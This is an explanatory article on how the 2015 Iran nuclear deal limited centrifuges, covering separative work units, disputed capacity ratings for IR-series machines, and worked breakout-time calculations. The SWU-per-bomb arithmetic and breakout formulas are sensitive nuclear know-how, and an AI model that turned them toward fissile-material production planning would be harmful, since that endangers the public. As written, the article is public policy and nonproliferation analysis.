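# Counting centrifuges by model and separative capacity in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

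## What the 2015 deal limited and how enrichment capacity is measured

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually called the Iran nuclear deal, on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, many of them for 10 or 15 years, in return for relief from sanctions. Implementation began on 16 January 2016, when the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) announced that Iran had completed the preparatory steps (*Iran and the IAEA*, IAEA Bulletin, 2016). The IAEA, the international body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, was not a party to the deal, but its inspectors checked that Iran kept to the limits.

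Several of those limits concerned gas centrifuges, the machines Iran uses to enrich uranium. For ten years, Iran could enrich with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. The negotiators set this limit as a number of machines of a named model rather than as an amount of enrichment per year, although a standard unit for that amount has existed since the 1940s.

### Uranium, centrifuges and cascades

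Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so most reactors and all uranium bombs need uranium with a higher share of it than is found in nature. Raising that share is called enrichment. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90% or more. The IAEA calls uranium below 20% "low enriched" and uranium at 20% or above "high enriched".

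The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so operators separate them by their small difference in mass. They first convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a rotor. The physicist John Holdren writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, that the rotor turns at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more and drives the slightly heavier molecules towards the wall. The gas near the axis ends up a little richer in uranium-235. One pipe draws off this richer gas, the product, and another draws off the poorer gas, which engineers call the waste or tails.

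A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Each machine passes its richer gas forward to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the previous one. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, an IR-1 cascade has 164 or 174 centrifuges.

### Separative work

Kilograms of product are a poor measure of what an enrichment plant does, because a kilogram at 90% takes far more effort than a kilogram at 4%. The physicist Paul Dirac treated the problem in 1941. His solution was to assign a "value" to any quantity of uranium, equal to its mass times a function of its concentration. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, define the separative work of a machine or plant as the gain in value between what goes in and what comes out. The value function is

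V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

where x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the material and ln is the natural logarithm. The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The result is in separative work units (SWU).

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how well sorted the material is. Its form is chosen so that a machine does the same separative work at any feed concentration. Suppose a centrifuge splits feed of concentration x into two equal streams at x + d and x − d, with d small. The gain in value per kilogram of feed is then about ½d²V″(x), where V″ is the second derivative of V. The step d is proportional to x(1 − x), since a nearly pure gas contains little of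 the other isotope to separate. The gain is therefore the same at every concentration only if V″(x) is proportional to 1/(x²(1 − x)²). Integrating twice gives the function above, and the constants of integration drop out because both total mass and uranium-235 balance between input and output. *SWU for You and Me* (2009) also obtains the function by integration. Because the gain does not depend on concentration, a single number can describe a centrifuge's capacity, whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material.

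Take 1 kg of uranium at 3.67%, the highest level that the deal permitted. The feed is natural uranium at 0.711%, and the operator leaves 0.3% in the waste. No uranium disappears, so the feed required is (p − w)/(f − w) = (3.67 − 0.3)/(0.711 − 0.3), or 8.20 kg, and the waste is 7.20 kg. The value function is 3.03 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, and rounding only at the end, gives

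3.03 + 41.55 − 39.92 = 4.66 SWU

The product has a lower value per kilogram than the feed because, at 3.67% uranium-235, it is closer to an even mixture than natural uranium is. The gain comes from the 7.2 kg of waste, which is purer uranium-238 than the feed.

The operator chooses the concentration of uranium-235 in the waste. A lower concentration requires less feed but more separative work. With 0.2% left in the waste instead of 0.3%, the same kilogram of product would need only 6.8 kg of feed but 5.8 SWU. *Another Dirac* (2010) points out that leaving more uranium-235 in the waste can be worthwhile when uranium hexafluoride is plentiful.

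An SWU is an amount of work, as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. The capacity of a machine or plant is measured in SWU a year. A plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, running for a whole year, could make about 215 kg of the 3.67% uranium in the example. Many writers on Iran cause confusion by dropping the "a year", and some treat the unit itself as annual, including Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson in their otherwise careful 2015 analysis for the Washington Institute, *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*.

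A kilogram can also mean either a kilogram of uranium or a kilogram of uranium hexafluoride gas, which is only 67.6% uranium by mass. Converting a figure from gas to uranium therefore reduces it by about a third. In August 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave the practical output of an IR-1 as "less than 2 SWUs". Heinonen and Henderson assumed that he was counting gas, which would make it about 1.3 in uranium. Confusing the two units would skew an estimate of Iran's whole capacity by the same proportion. The figures below follow the usual convention and use kilograms of uranium.

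### Why one plant can make fuel or bomb material

Making fuel for commercial reactors takes a great deal of separative work because they consume tonnes of uranium. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that a year's fuel for a large power reactor, at 3.3% uranium-235, takes about 109,000 SWU. Producing enough 90% uranium for one bomb, by the IAEA's benchmark, takes 5,360 SWU starting from natural uranium. A plant that could fuel one such reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year.

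It could make more bombs if it started from its own reactor fuel. By the same estimates, feeding in uranium enriched to 3.3% raises the total to 52 bombs a year, or 85 if the operator accepts wasting more of the uranium-235. Most of the work in making weapon-grade uranium comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 5% has only 19, so most of the unwanted atoms are already gone. According to Holdren, enriching to 5% takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%.

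A stock of enriched uranium represents separative work already done, and a limit on centrifuges alone would not have restricted it. The deal therefore also set two 15-year limits on the uranium itself. Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67%, and it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. That amount of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium, which takes about 940 SWU to enrich to 3.67%.

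### Iran's machines before the deal and under it

Iran's centrifuges carry the label IR and a number. The IR-1 derives from an early Dutch design that Iran acquired from Pakistan, and for years it was the only model Iran used for production. By 2015 Iran had also built the IR-2m, IR-4, IR-5, IR-6, IR-6s and a prototype of the IR-8, but it had installed only the IR-2m in significant numbers at its main production plant. The deal also listed an IR-7. These later models are called advanced centrifuges, and analysts estimate that each has several times the output of an IR-1.

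Officials commonly said Iran had "about 19,000" centrifuges before the deal. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (November 2015) lists 19,138 at two sites, the main plant at Natanz and a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow. Many were not enriching uranium. An interim agreement had frozen the programme during the negotiations, and at Natanz Iran was feeding uranium into 54 of its 90 IR-1 cascades. It had never fed any into its six IR-2m cascades. According to Lewis's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal*, it was running 696 machines at Fordow.

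| Site | Installed before the deal | Allowed under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | 15,420 IR-1 (9,156 enriching) and 1,008 IR-2m (none enriching) | 5,060 IR-1, enriching |
| Fordow | 2,710 IR-1 (696 enriching) | 1,044 IR-1, none enriching uranium |
| Total | 19,138 | 6,104 |

The total leaves out the pilot plant at Natanz, where Iran tests new designs. The IAEA counted another 709 machines there in November 2015, including one nearly full-size cascade of IR-2m machines and one of IR-4 machines. Adding them changes the number of machines only slightly but has a larger effect on capacity, since just over half (356) were advanced models.

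*Annex I*, the deal's technical annex, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the limits. For 10 years, the 5,060 machines at Natanz could be arranged in no more than 30 cascades, and the IAEA (2016) found exactly that number in place once the deal was in force. For 15 years, Fordow could keep 1,044 IR-1 machines but no nuclear material. Up to 348 of them could separate stable isotopes of other elements, and the rest had to stay idle. Iran had to store the surplus machines, including all the IR-2m machines from the production hall, under IAEA monitoring. It could keep testing some advanced models in small numbers, as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from the tests.

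The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, an outline from April 2015, presented this as a cut of about two-thirds in installed centrifuges. That is correct, but the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at the two sites fell by only a little under half, from 9,852 to 5,060.

### Breakout time and the significant quantity

American officials justified the number of machines by its effect on breakout time, which the White House defined as the time Iran would need "to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon". In April 2015 it put that time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least one year for at least ten years. The estimate is based on the machines and stocks that Iran has declared, and covers only the time needed to produce the uranium. Holdren cites estimates that building a weapon would take a further month to a year.

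"Enough for one weapon" usually means one significant quantity. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For high enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal, converts this to about 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90%, or about 40 kg of uranium hexafluoride. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the nuclear analyst Ed Lyman, who describes a significant quantity as roughly the amount for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb.

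The IAEA chose the significant quantity for planning inspections and included an allowance for losses in manufacture. The guide calls it "somewhat arbitrary" because an implosion device could use less. Lewis reports a different objection, which is that many experts doubt Iran would ever start a crisis by racing to a single bomb in a plant full of inspectors, and some worry more about a secret site. Breakout time does not account for such a site. Negotiators can still use it to compare different sets of limits on declared plants, and for that the significant quantity mainly has to stay the same from one estimate to the next.

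The comparison requires capacity, which can be worked out from the number of machines only if their model is known. Adding 15,420 IR-1 machines to 1,008 IR-2m machines gives 16,428 centrifuges, but an IR-2m does several times the work of an IR-1. A model-specific count, which the 2015 deal used, limits the number of machines of one named model and keeps all other models out of production. A model-neutral count would cap the total number of machines, so Iran could have replaced old machines with better ones without exceeding its limit. A capacity cap would fix the SWU a year and let Iran choose the machines. Shortly before the deal was complete, Heinonen and Henderson argued for a capacity cap of 5,000 SWU a year. The deal's wording has elements of both a model-specific count and a capacity cap, since it limits Iran's "enrichment capacity" to a number of IR-1 machines. Whether it is better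 to count one model, every model or capacity itself depends partly on how well outsiders can tell what a given machine can do.

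## Estimating how much each centrifuge model can enrich

A centrifuge model's rating is the amount of separative work, in SWU a year, that one machine can do. Iran has published no ratings beyond occasional claims by officials, and before the deal the IAEA did not supply them either. Barzashka and Oelrich explain in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the agency accepted that separative capacity was commercially sensitive, so its inspectors did not collect it directly. Outsiders have had to estimate the ratings themselves, which they can do from the physics of the rotor, from tests on one machine or a small cascade, or from the uranium that a whole plant has processed. Serious estimates for the IR-1 have ranged from 0.44 to 3 SWU a year, and much of that spread comes from the choice of method.

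### Theory

A theoretical rating starts from the rotor's length and speed. Dirac derived an upper limit on the separative work that any gas centrifuge can do, and Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives it as

maximum = Dρ × (ΔM·v² / 2RT)² × πZ/2

Here v is the speed of the rotor wall, Z is the rotor's length and T is the temperature of the gas. ΔM is the difference in mass between a mole of each isotope (0.003 kg), and R is the gas constant. Dρ describes how readily the gas diffuses, and is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ kg per metre per second for uranium hexafluoride. The limit is proportional to the length and to the fourth power of the speed, so a rotor that spins 10% faster could in principle do 46% more work.

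Glaser applies the formula to a machine like the IR-1, with an aluminium rotor 1.8 metres long, a wall speed of 320 metres a second and a gas temperature of 320 kelvin. The result is 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ kg a second, which is 6.5 SWU a year measured by the mass of the gas, or 4.4 measured by the mass of the uranium in it. Glaser's table lists 5.0, but 4.4 fits the efficiency and final rating given beside it. A real machine falls well short of this limit because the gas does not circulate inside the rotor in the ideal pattern. Using a model of that circulation from the early 1980s, Glaser estimates an efficiency of 56%, which reduces the output to 2.5 SWU a year.

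He makes the same calculation for the P-2, the Pakistani machine on which Iran based the IR-2m and IR-4. Its rotor is only a metre long, but it is made of high-strength steel and can spin at 485 metres a second. The limit is 13 SWU a year and the estimated rating is 6. In very fast machines, output grows only with the square of the speed, because most of the gas is pressed against the wall and the middle of the rotor is almost empty.

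The accuracy of this method depends on how well the analyst knows the design, and governments have classified centrifuge research since 1960. Analysts disagreed about which European machine the IR-1 came from. Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010), a post by Joshua Pollack on a blog for arms control specialists, describes the disagreement. David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, believed that the IR-1 was a copy of the 4M, which could do about 3 SWU a year. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported that it came from two other designs, the SNOR and the CNOR. The CNOR had six rotor segments, each contributing about 0.5 SWU a year, so the IR-1, with four segments, would do about 2 SWU a year. Houston Wood, an American centrifuge expert, used computer codes from the US enrichment programme to calculate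 a maximum of 2.1 to 2.2 SWU a year.

### Tests on single machines and small cascades

Engineers can avoid some of these assumptions by feeding gas into a machine and measuring what comes out. They usually begin with one centrifuge and move on to cascades of about 10 and then 20. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) traces this process for the IR-6. Iran was feeding gas into single machines by early 2013 and testing small cascades by that August. Larger cascades came much later, with 72 machines in early 2020 and 164 by August 2021.

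A centrifuge usually produces less in a full cascade than it does alone, so a cascade of 164 machines delivers less than 164 times the output of one. Barzashka and Oelrich say this happens because gas of different concentrations mixes as it passes between stages, which undoes some of the separation, and because some uranium stays behind in the pipes and machines. Test results are also hard for outsiders to check, since most published figures come from officials whom the analysts do not name.

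### Working back from a plant's output

To back-calculate a centrifuge's capacity, the analyst uses the SWU formula to find the separative work from the uranium that went into a plant and the enriched uranium that came out, then divides by the number of machines and the time. This requires no knowledge of the rotor. Before the deal, the IAEA's regular reports on Natanz contained nearly all the data needed.

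According to *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010), Iran fed 2,516 kg of natural uranium hexafluoride into the cascades in the reporting period from 23 November 2009 to 29 January 2010. Iran estimated that this produced 257 kg of gas enriched to about 3.5% uranium-235. Over the same period, the number of machines receiving gas fell from 3,936 to 3,772.

The masses are in gas, so they have to be multiplied by 0.676 to give uranium. That makes 1,701 kg of feed and 174 kg of product, which leaves 1,527 kg of waste. Nobody reported the concentration of the waste, but the uranium-235 that did not leave in the product must be there:

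(1,701 × 0.711% − 174 × 3.5%) / 1,527 = 0.39%

The value function is 3.08 for the product, 5.49 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, and rounding only at the end, gives

536 + 8,383 − 8,281 = 638 SWU

The period lasted 67 days, so the plant was producing 638 × 365/67, or about 3,480 SWU a year. That is 0.88 SWU a year per machine using the number of machines at the start of the period, or 0.92 using the number at the end. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) lists the same values for the period.

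The result is very sensitive to the amount of product. The 257 kg was Iran's own estimate, while IAEA inspectors had measured only 159 kg in the product cylinders. Albright and Walrond attribute the missing 98 kg mainly to the cold traps, chilled vessels that collect the gas as a solid before it reaches the cylinders. Iran had emptied the traps for an inventory in November and was filling them again. Using 159 kg instead would cut the rating by half, to about 0.46. Leaving out some of the product lowers the rating both by reducing the amount of enriched uranium counted and by treating the missing uranium as waste, which makes the waste look richer than it was. With the same masses, a product concentration of 3.8% instead of 3.5% would raise the rating by about a fifth.

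The result is a minimum for two further reasons. The IAEA counted all the machines in cascades that were receiving gas, and some may have been broken or switched off. Operators also emptied slightly enriched gas from troubled cascades into dump tanks to keep it from diluting the product, and the calculation leaves this gas out. In their 2011 study, Albright and Walrond estimate that enriching this gas took about 10% of the total separative work.

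The same study repeats the calculation for each reporting period from late 2007. The average was between 0.49 and 0.64 SWU a year from February to October 2009, reached about 0.92 in early 2010 and had fallen to 0.74 by August 2011. Iran had planned to use 10 kg of feed for each kilogram of product, but by 2011 it was using 13 kg.

Albright and Walrond could not determine the cause from the available data, but they suggest several possibilities. After the Stuxnet computer worm led to the destruction of about 1,000 machines, those still running may have been mostly in an older and better part of the plant. This would have raised the average until Iran brought the affected cascades back. Ageing and poor manufacture may also have contributed. The average changed even though all the machines were IR-1s, so a plant rating describes a specific group of machines over a few months.

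### The dispute over the IR-1

Pollack collected 33 published estimates of the IR-1's rating, from 2003 to early 2010. The earliest were between 6 and 15 SWU a year. Hibbs reported them from officials and Iranian data when inspectors had only just seen the machine. Pollack suspects the inspectors were comparing it with more modern centrifuges. Estimates fell each time new information appeared.

In 2006 the information came from Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who gave some figures in a television interview. Jeffrey Lewis used them in Arms Control Wonk's *More Fun With SWU* (2006). Aghazadeh had said that 48,000 centrifuges would make 30,000 kg of 3.5% uranium a year from ten times as much feed. That ratio implies waste of 0.4%, and at 0.4% each kilogram of product takes 3.64 SWU. The rating was therefore

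3.64 × 30,000 / 48,000 = 2.3 SWU a year

Lewis noted that this was close to what American officials seemed to be assuming. But the figure was for a plant that Iran was still planning, and Iran had completed only its first 164-machine cascade at the time. If Aghazadeh was counting kilograms of gas, the figure would fall to about 1.5. Aghazadeh also described a 164-machine cascade, and Albright and the physicist Richard Garwin each calculated about 1.4 from that description.

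The IR-1's rating became publicly disputed in September 2009, when Western leaders revealed that Iran was building the plant at Fordow. It was to hold 3,000 IR-1 machines, and American officials called it the right size for "a bomb or two a year". That estimate depended on how much each IR-1 could enrich. In Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential*, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control tried ratings of 0.5, 1 and 2 SWU for the 3,000 machines, and the time to a first bomb ranged from two years at the lowest rating to six months at the highest.

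Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that November that Fordow was too small to be of much use to a weapons programme on its own. They rated each centrifuge at 0.44 SWU a year, a figure Barzashka defends in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* as derived from the most credible public data, the IAEA's. In *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich wrote that the higher figures in circulation rested on hearsay at best and circular citations at worst.

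Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) explain in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* that they back-calculated the 0.44 figure from almost a year of operation, 18 November 2008 to 30 October 2009. They took the feed and product from the inspectors' measurements, allowed for uranium held up in the plant, and used the average number of machines. They calculated from the uranium-235 balance that the waste contained 0.46% uranium-235. They then assumed that the machines at Fordow would do no better in the near term than those at Natanz.

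The Institute for Science and International Security disagreed with both the rating and the assumption. In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Brannan (2009) calculated 0.6 to 0.7 SWU from nine months of output in 2009 and called even this "undoubtedly too low". They thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU was reasonable for new cascades at Fordow, because Iran was gaining experience, and gave 3 SWU as the theoretical maximum.

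They objected mainly to the machine count, believing that many of the centrifuges the IAEA counted were idle or broken, which would make the working ones look less productive than they were. As evidence, they noted that Natanz produced a steady 2.75 kg of enriched gas a day between June and October 2009 while the number of machines fell from about 4,920 to 3,936.

A few days later, in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, Albright and Brannan (2009) tested the figure of 0.44 SWU per machine per year against Natanz's output. At that capacity, 3,936 machines would provide 1,732 SWU a year. With waste at 0.4% uranium-235, as Iran had declared, that was enough to produce 704 kg of enriched gas a year, but Natanz was producing at a rate of about 996 kg a year. With waste at 0.25%, which they attributed to the FAS analysis, it was enough for only 532 kg.

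Barzashka and Oelrich answered that they had used 0.25% only in separate examples and that their figure for Natanz was 0.46%. Using 0.46% in the Institute's calculation raises the predicted output to about 770 kg, which still leaves a gap. They said the gap closed when the calculation also used the right number of machines and the inspectors' measurements of product. They acknowledged that it had to close, because they had derived the 0.44 from those same numbers. The agreement showed that their arithmetic was consistent, but not that the measurements had captured all of the product.

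They had a stronger answer on idle machines. Using the lowest machine count in each reporting period would raise their rating only from 0.44 to 0.47. The Institute's argument would matter much only if at least half of the machines the IAEA listed as operating were idle. They also doubted the evidence of steady output, because it came from Iran's logbooks. By their calculation, the logbooks implied that the rating had more than doubled within months, from 0.46 to 1.0, while the inspectors' measurements implied a rise from 0.43 to 0.49.

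Pollack first tried to settle the matter by averaging. In Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009), he combined the latest estimates of actual performance and got a mean of 0.97 SWU, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.83. An interval that wide could accommodate almost anyone. In February 2010, however, Albright and Walrond published a new range for the Institute of 0.5 to 1.0, and Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) announced a truce. Pollack listed five estimates that now largely overlapped:

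| Source | SWU a year |
|---|---|
| Andreas Persbo | 0.59–0.79 |
| Wisconsin Project | 0.5 |
| Oelrich and Barzashka (FAS) | 0.44–0.88, with the top of the range "highly unlikely" |
| Scott Kemp | 0.6–0.9 |
| Albright and Walrond (the Institute) | 0.5–1.0 |

He cautioned that not everyone involved would agree the argument was over, and that none of the experts had given a confidence level for their range.

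New evidence on the product arrived later that month. Barzashka and Oelrich had distrusted Iran's logbooks because they believed the logbooks overstated production. In 2008 an error in Iran's calculations had made its estimate differ considerably from the IAEA's inventory, but in 2009 the two were close. Albright and Walrond report that the 2009 inventory found about 969 kg of enriched gas from the previous year, while Iran had estimated 924 kg and the inspectors had measured only 814 kg in the cylinders. The inventory and Iran's estimate cover periods that differ by about two weeks, which accounts for most of the gap between them. The cylinder measurements were low because they left out the cold traps, so Iran's figures were the better guide for 2009.

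The two groups were still arguing in July 2010, when Oelrich told the *Financial Times* that Iran's centrifuges were working at 20% efficiency. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *What is Iran’s competence in operating centrifuges?*, replied that the machines were averaging 0.9 SWU, or 45 to 66% of an Iranian target, which they put at 1.36 to 2. By then much of the disagreement was about dates and what counted as full efficiency. The Institute's later figures for most of 2009, 0.49 to 0.64, are closer to the FAS rating than to the 1.0 to 1.5 that Albright and Brannan expected of new cascades. But the average rose to about 0.9 in 2010, so even a rating based on the plant's own record can quickly go out of date.

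### Ratings for the newer models

There is less public information on the advanced centrifuges because Iran ran them only in tests for years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) has the most useful figures because it separates theoretical ratings from those achieved in operation. Many of its figures come from unnamed "knowledgeable officials", the kind of source that FAS had objected to in 2009. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) has more recent figures, and Voûte and Lincy collect the claims of Iranian officials. In the table below, the theoretical, test and cascade values for the advanced models come from the 2016 report. All values are in SWU per machine per year. They are based on kilograms of uranium, except perhaps for Iran's claims and the upper ends of Iran Watch's ranges.

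| Model | Theoretical | Single machine or small cascade | Full cascade | Iran Watch, 2025 | Iran's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2–3 | no figure | 0.7–1.0 (Natanz, 2010–11) | about 0.8 | 2–3 |
| IR-2m | about 4.6 (implied) | above 3.7 | 3.7 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| IR-4 | about 4.8 (implied) | above 3.8 | 3.8 | 4–5 | 6 |
| IR-6 | 8.1 | 6.8 | about 6.5 (estimate) | 6–10 | 10 |
| IR-8 | 16.2 | no figure | about 13 (estimate) | 16–24 | 20–24 |
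| IR-9 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 34–50 | 40–50 |

Only the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4 have full-cascade values based on operating experience. According to the 2016 report, the IR-2m and IR-4 achieved about 80% of their theoretical ratings in production-scale cascades, which implies theoretical values of about 4.6 and 4.8. The Institute applied the same 80% factor to the IR-6 and IR-8. At the time, Iran had run the IR-6 only singly and in small cascades and had not yet enriched uranium in the IR-8.

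For the IR-2m and IR-4, Iran Watch starts from the capacity of the Pakistani P-2, which explains why its range is higher than the Institute's cascade values. For the IR-6 and later models, it takes the bottom of each range from a 2021 survey by the Institute and the top from claims by Iranian officials or media. Iran Watch suggests that those claims may count kilograms of gas instead of the usual kilograms of uranium, which would make them 1.47 times too high. Converting to uranium lowers Iran's claim of 10 SWU for the IR-6 to 6.8, exactly the value in the small-test column, and the upper claim of 24 for the IR-8 to about 16, close to its theoretical rating. These results fit the explanation well but are not conclusive, since the officials behind the 2016 figures may have relied on Iranian data themselves.

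The difference in units can account for at most part of the gap for the IR-1. Even if Iran's claim of 2 to 3 SWU is in gas, it would come to 1.4 to 2 SWU in uranium, about twice what the plant achieved. Claims for the largest machines have hardly been tested. In May 2025 Iran had one IR-8 and one IR-9 installed at its declared sites, and neither was accumulating enriched uranium. The same was true of the IR-7, which Iran Watch puts at 11 to 20 SWU. Two other models, the IR-5 (6 to 10 SWU) and the smaller IR-6s (3 to 6 SWU), were used for production only in groups of 28 and 20 machines.

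Iran has since run the IR-6 in full cascades, and its output has been lower than the Institute estimated in 2016. In *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) found that it was achieving about half of its theoretical output for a single machine and two-thirds of the output they expected at production scale. By the 2016 figures, that would be a little over 4 SWU a year. They suspected design problems or a lack of high-quality parts. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, the Princeton physicist Rob Goldston calculates from the IAEA's May 2025 report that a cascade of 175 IR-6 machines could do 912 SWU a year, or 5.2 per machine. Iran may have improved the machines since 2022, or the two calculations may differ in their assumptions. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* also assumes that the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 perform below their nominal ratings.

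A rating is therefore useful only if readers know its unit, the size of the cascade and whether anyone measured the output. If the rating comes from plant data, they also need to know the period it covers and how the analyst counted the machines and the product. Comparing two models using ratings for different conditions can produce a large error. Dividing Iran's claimed 10 SWU for the IR-6 by Iran Watch's 0.8 for the IR-1 makes one IR-6 worth more than 12 IR-1s. Goldston's figure for the IR-6 in a full cascade makes it worth between six and seven.

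## Turning a number of centrifuges into a breakout time

With a rating for the IR-1, an analyst can turn a number of machines into a breakout time. The calculation takes the separative work needed for one bomb, subtracts the work already stored in Iran's enriched uranium, and divides the rest by what the machines can do in a year:

breakout time = (SWU for one bomb − SWU in the stock) / (number of machines × rating)

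The White House said the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, but it released few of the inputs behind that estimate. The calculation below is an idealised check on the claim, not the government's own model.

### An idealised check

Suppose that all 5,060 machines at Natanz run continuously at 0.9 SWU a year each, about what they averaged in early 2010. Suppose also that Iran feeds them natural uranium and its whole permitted stock of enriched uranium, and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. It loses no material, needs no time to prepare the plant and brings no other machines into use.

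One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Making each kilogram from natural uranium takes 192.9 SWU by the SWU formula, so the whole quantity takes about 5,360 SWU.

The permitted stock of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride already holds about 940 SWU. This can simply be subtracted, because enriching uranium in two steps takes the same total work as enriching it in one, as long as the waste has the same concentration throughout. That leaves 4,420 SWU. The machines can do 5,060 × 0.9 = 4,554 SWU a year, so the time needed is

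4,420 / 4,554 = 0.97 years, or 11.6 months

The result is within two weeks of a year. Any delay in starting up would bring it to 12 months, as would a slightly lower rating of 0.87 SWU. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | SWU still needed | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 0.9 SWU, 0.3% waste, 300 kg stock | 4,420 | 4,554 | 11.6 |
| Rating of 0.7 SWU | 4,420 | 3,542 | 15.0 |
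| Rating of 1.0 SWU | 4,420 | 5,060 | 10.5 |
| Waste at 0.4% | 3,940 | 4,554 | 10.4 |
| No stock | 5,360 | 4,554 | 14.1 |

The rating affects the breakout time most. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 shortens the time by four and a half months, and both values fall within the range that Albright's institute gives for Natanz in 2010 and 2011. Leaving more uranium-235 in the waste saves a little over a month, but Iran would have to feed in 5.9 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 4.4. It probably had enough. JINSA's *Necessary Safeguards for a Final Deal with Iran*, a 2015 paper from a Washington group critical of the negotiations, describes Iran's stock of natural uranium hexafluoride as enough for several weapons.

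Using a rating that doesn't come from the plant's record can change the conclusion altogether. In their analysis for the Washington Institute, Heinonen and Henderson used the 1.3 SWU they had derived from Salehi's remark and concluded that breakout might take only seven or eight months. The idealised calculation gives 8.1 months. But they also noted that, according to IAEA data, the IR-1 only occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more. For the 1.3 figure to hold, all 5,060 machines would have to do better than that for months.

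The amount of uranium in a bomb matters almost as much as the rating. Iran Watch assumes a bomb takes 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium, of which 16 kg ends up in the finished core and the rest is lost in manufacture. Using 20 kg instead of 27.8 kg cuts the idealised time to 7.7 months. Some experts believe Iran could use less than half as much in the core if it accepted a smaller explosion. However, the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that a country that has never built a bomb would probably need the full significant quantity or more, because it would waste some.

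### What is known about the official estimate

The one-year estimate uses the IR-1's observed performance, not its theoretical rating, according to *Uranium*, the guide chapter on the deal's limits. It also assumes that Iran keeps its existing cascades, which are better suited to making reactor fuel than weapon-grade uranium. The Arms Control Association cites a 2015 *New York Times* report that the United States has its own cascade of IR-1s and uses it to test assumptions about their performance. If so, American officials had evidence that outside analysts lacked on the most important input to the estimate.

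According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the 12-month breakout time also depends on Iran having 5,060 IR-1s, 300 kg of low enriched uranium hexafluoride and no usable gas enriched to nearly 20%, and on its leaving its IR-2m machines in storage. The absence of 20% material is important because enriching to that level takes about 90% of the work of reaching weapon grade, according to the Arms Control Association. Before the 2013 interim agreement, Iran had about 200 kg of this gas, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment.

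In August 2015, the Institute's president gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the closest thing to an independent test of the official figure. His testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (Albright, 2015), included estimates that he and his colleagues had calculated with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. For about 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of gas, they found a mean breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12 months. Albright understood from American officials that their own methods gave similar results, and he agreed that the limits met the 12-month standard if Iran added no machines.

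His figure of 6,000 is close to the 6,104 machines that the deal let Iran keep installed, including those at Fordow that could not enrich uranium. The idealised calculation gives 9.6 months for 6,104 machines. To take 12 to 14 months, 6,000 machines would have to average between 0.63 and 0.74 SWU a year, well below the 0.9 assumed above. Part of the difference probably comes from using a plant laid out for reactor fuel to make weapon-grade uranium. Simply dividing work by capacity therefore tends to give a shorter breakout time than a detailed model does.

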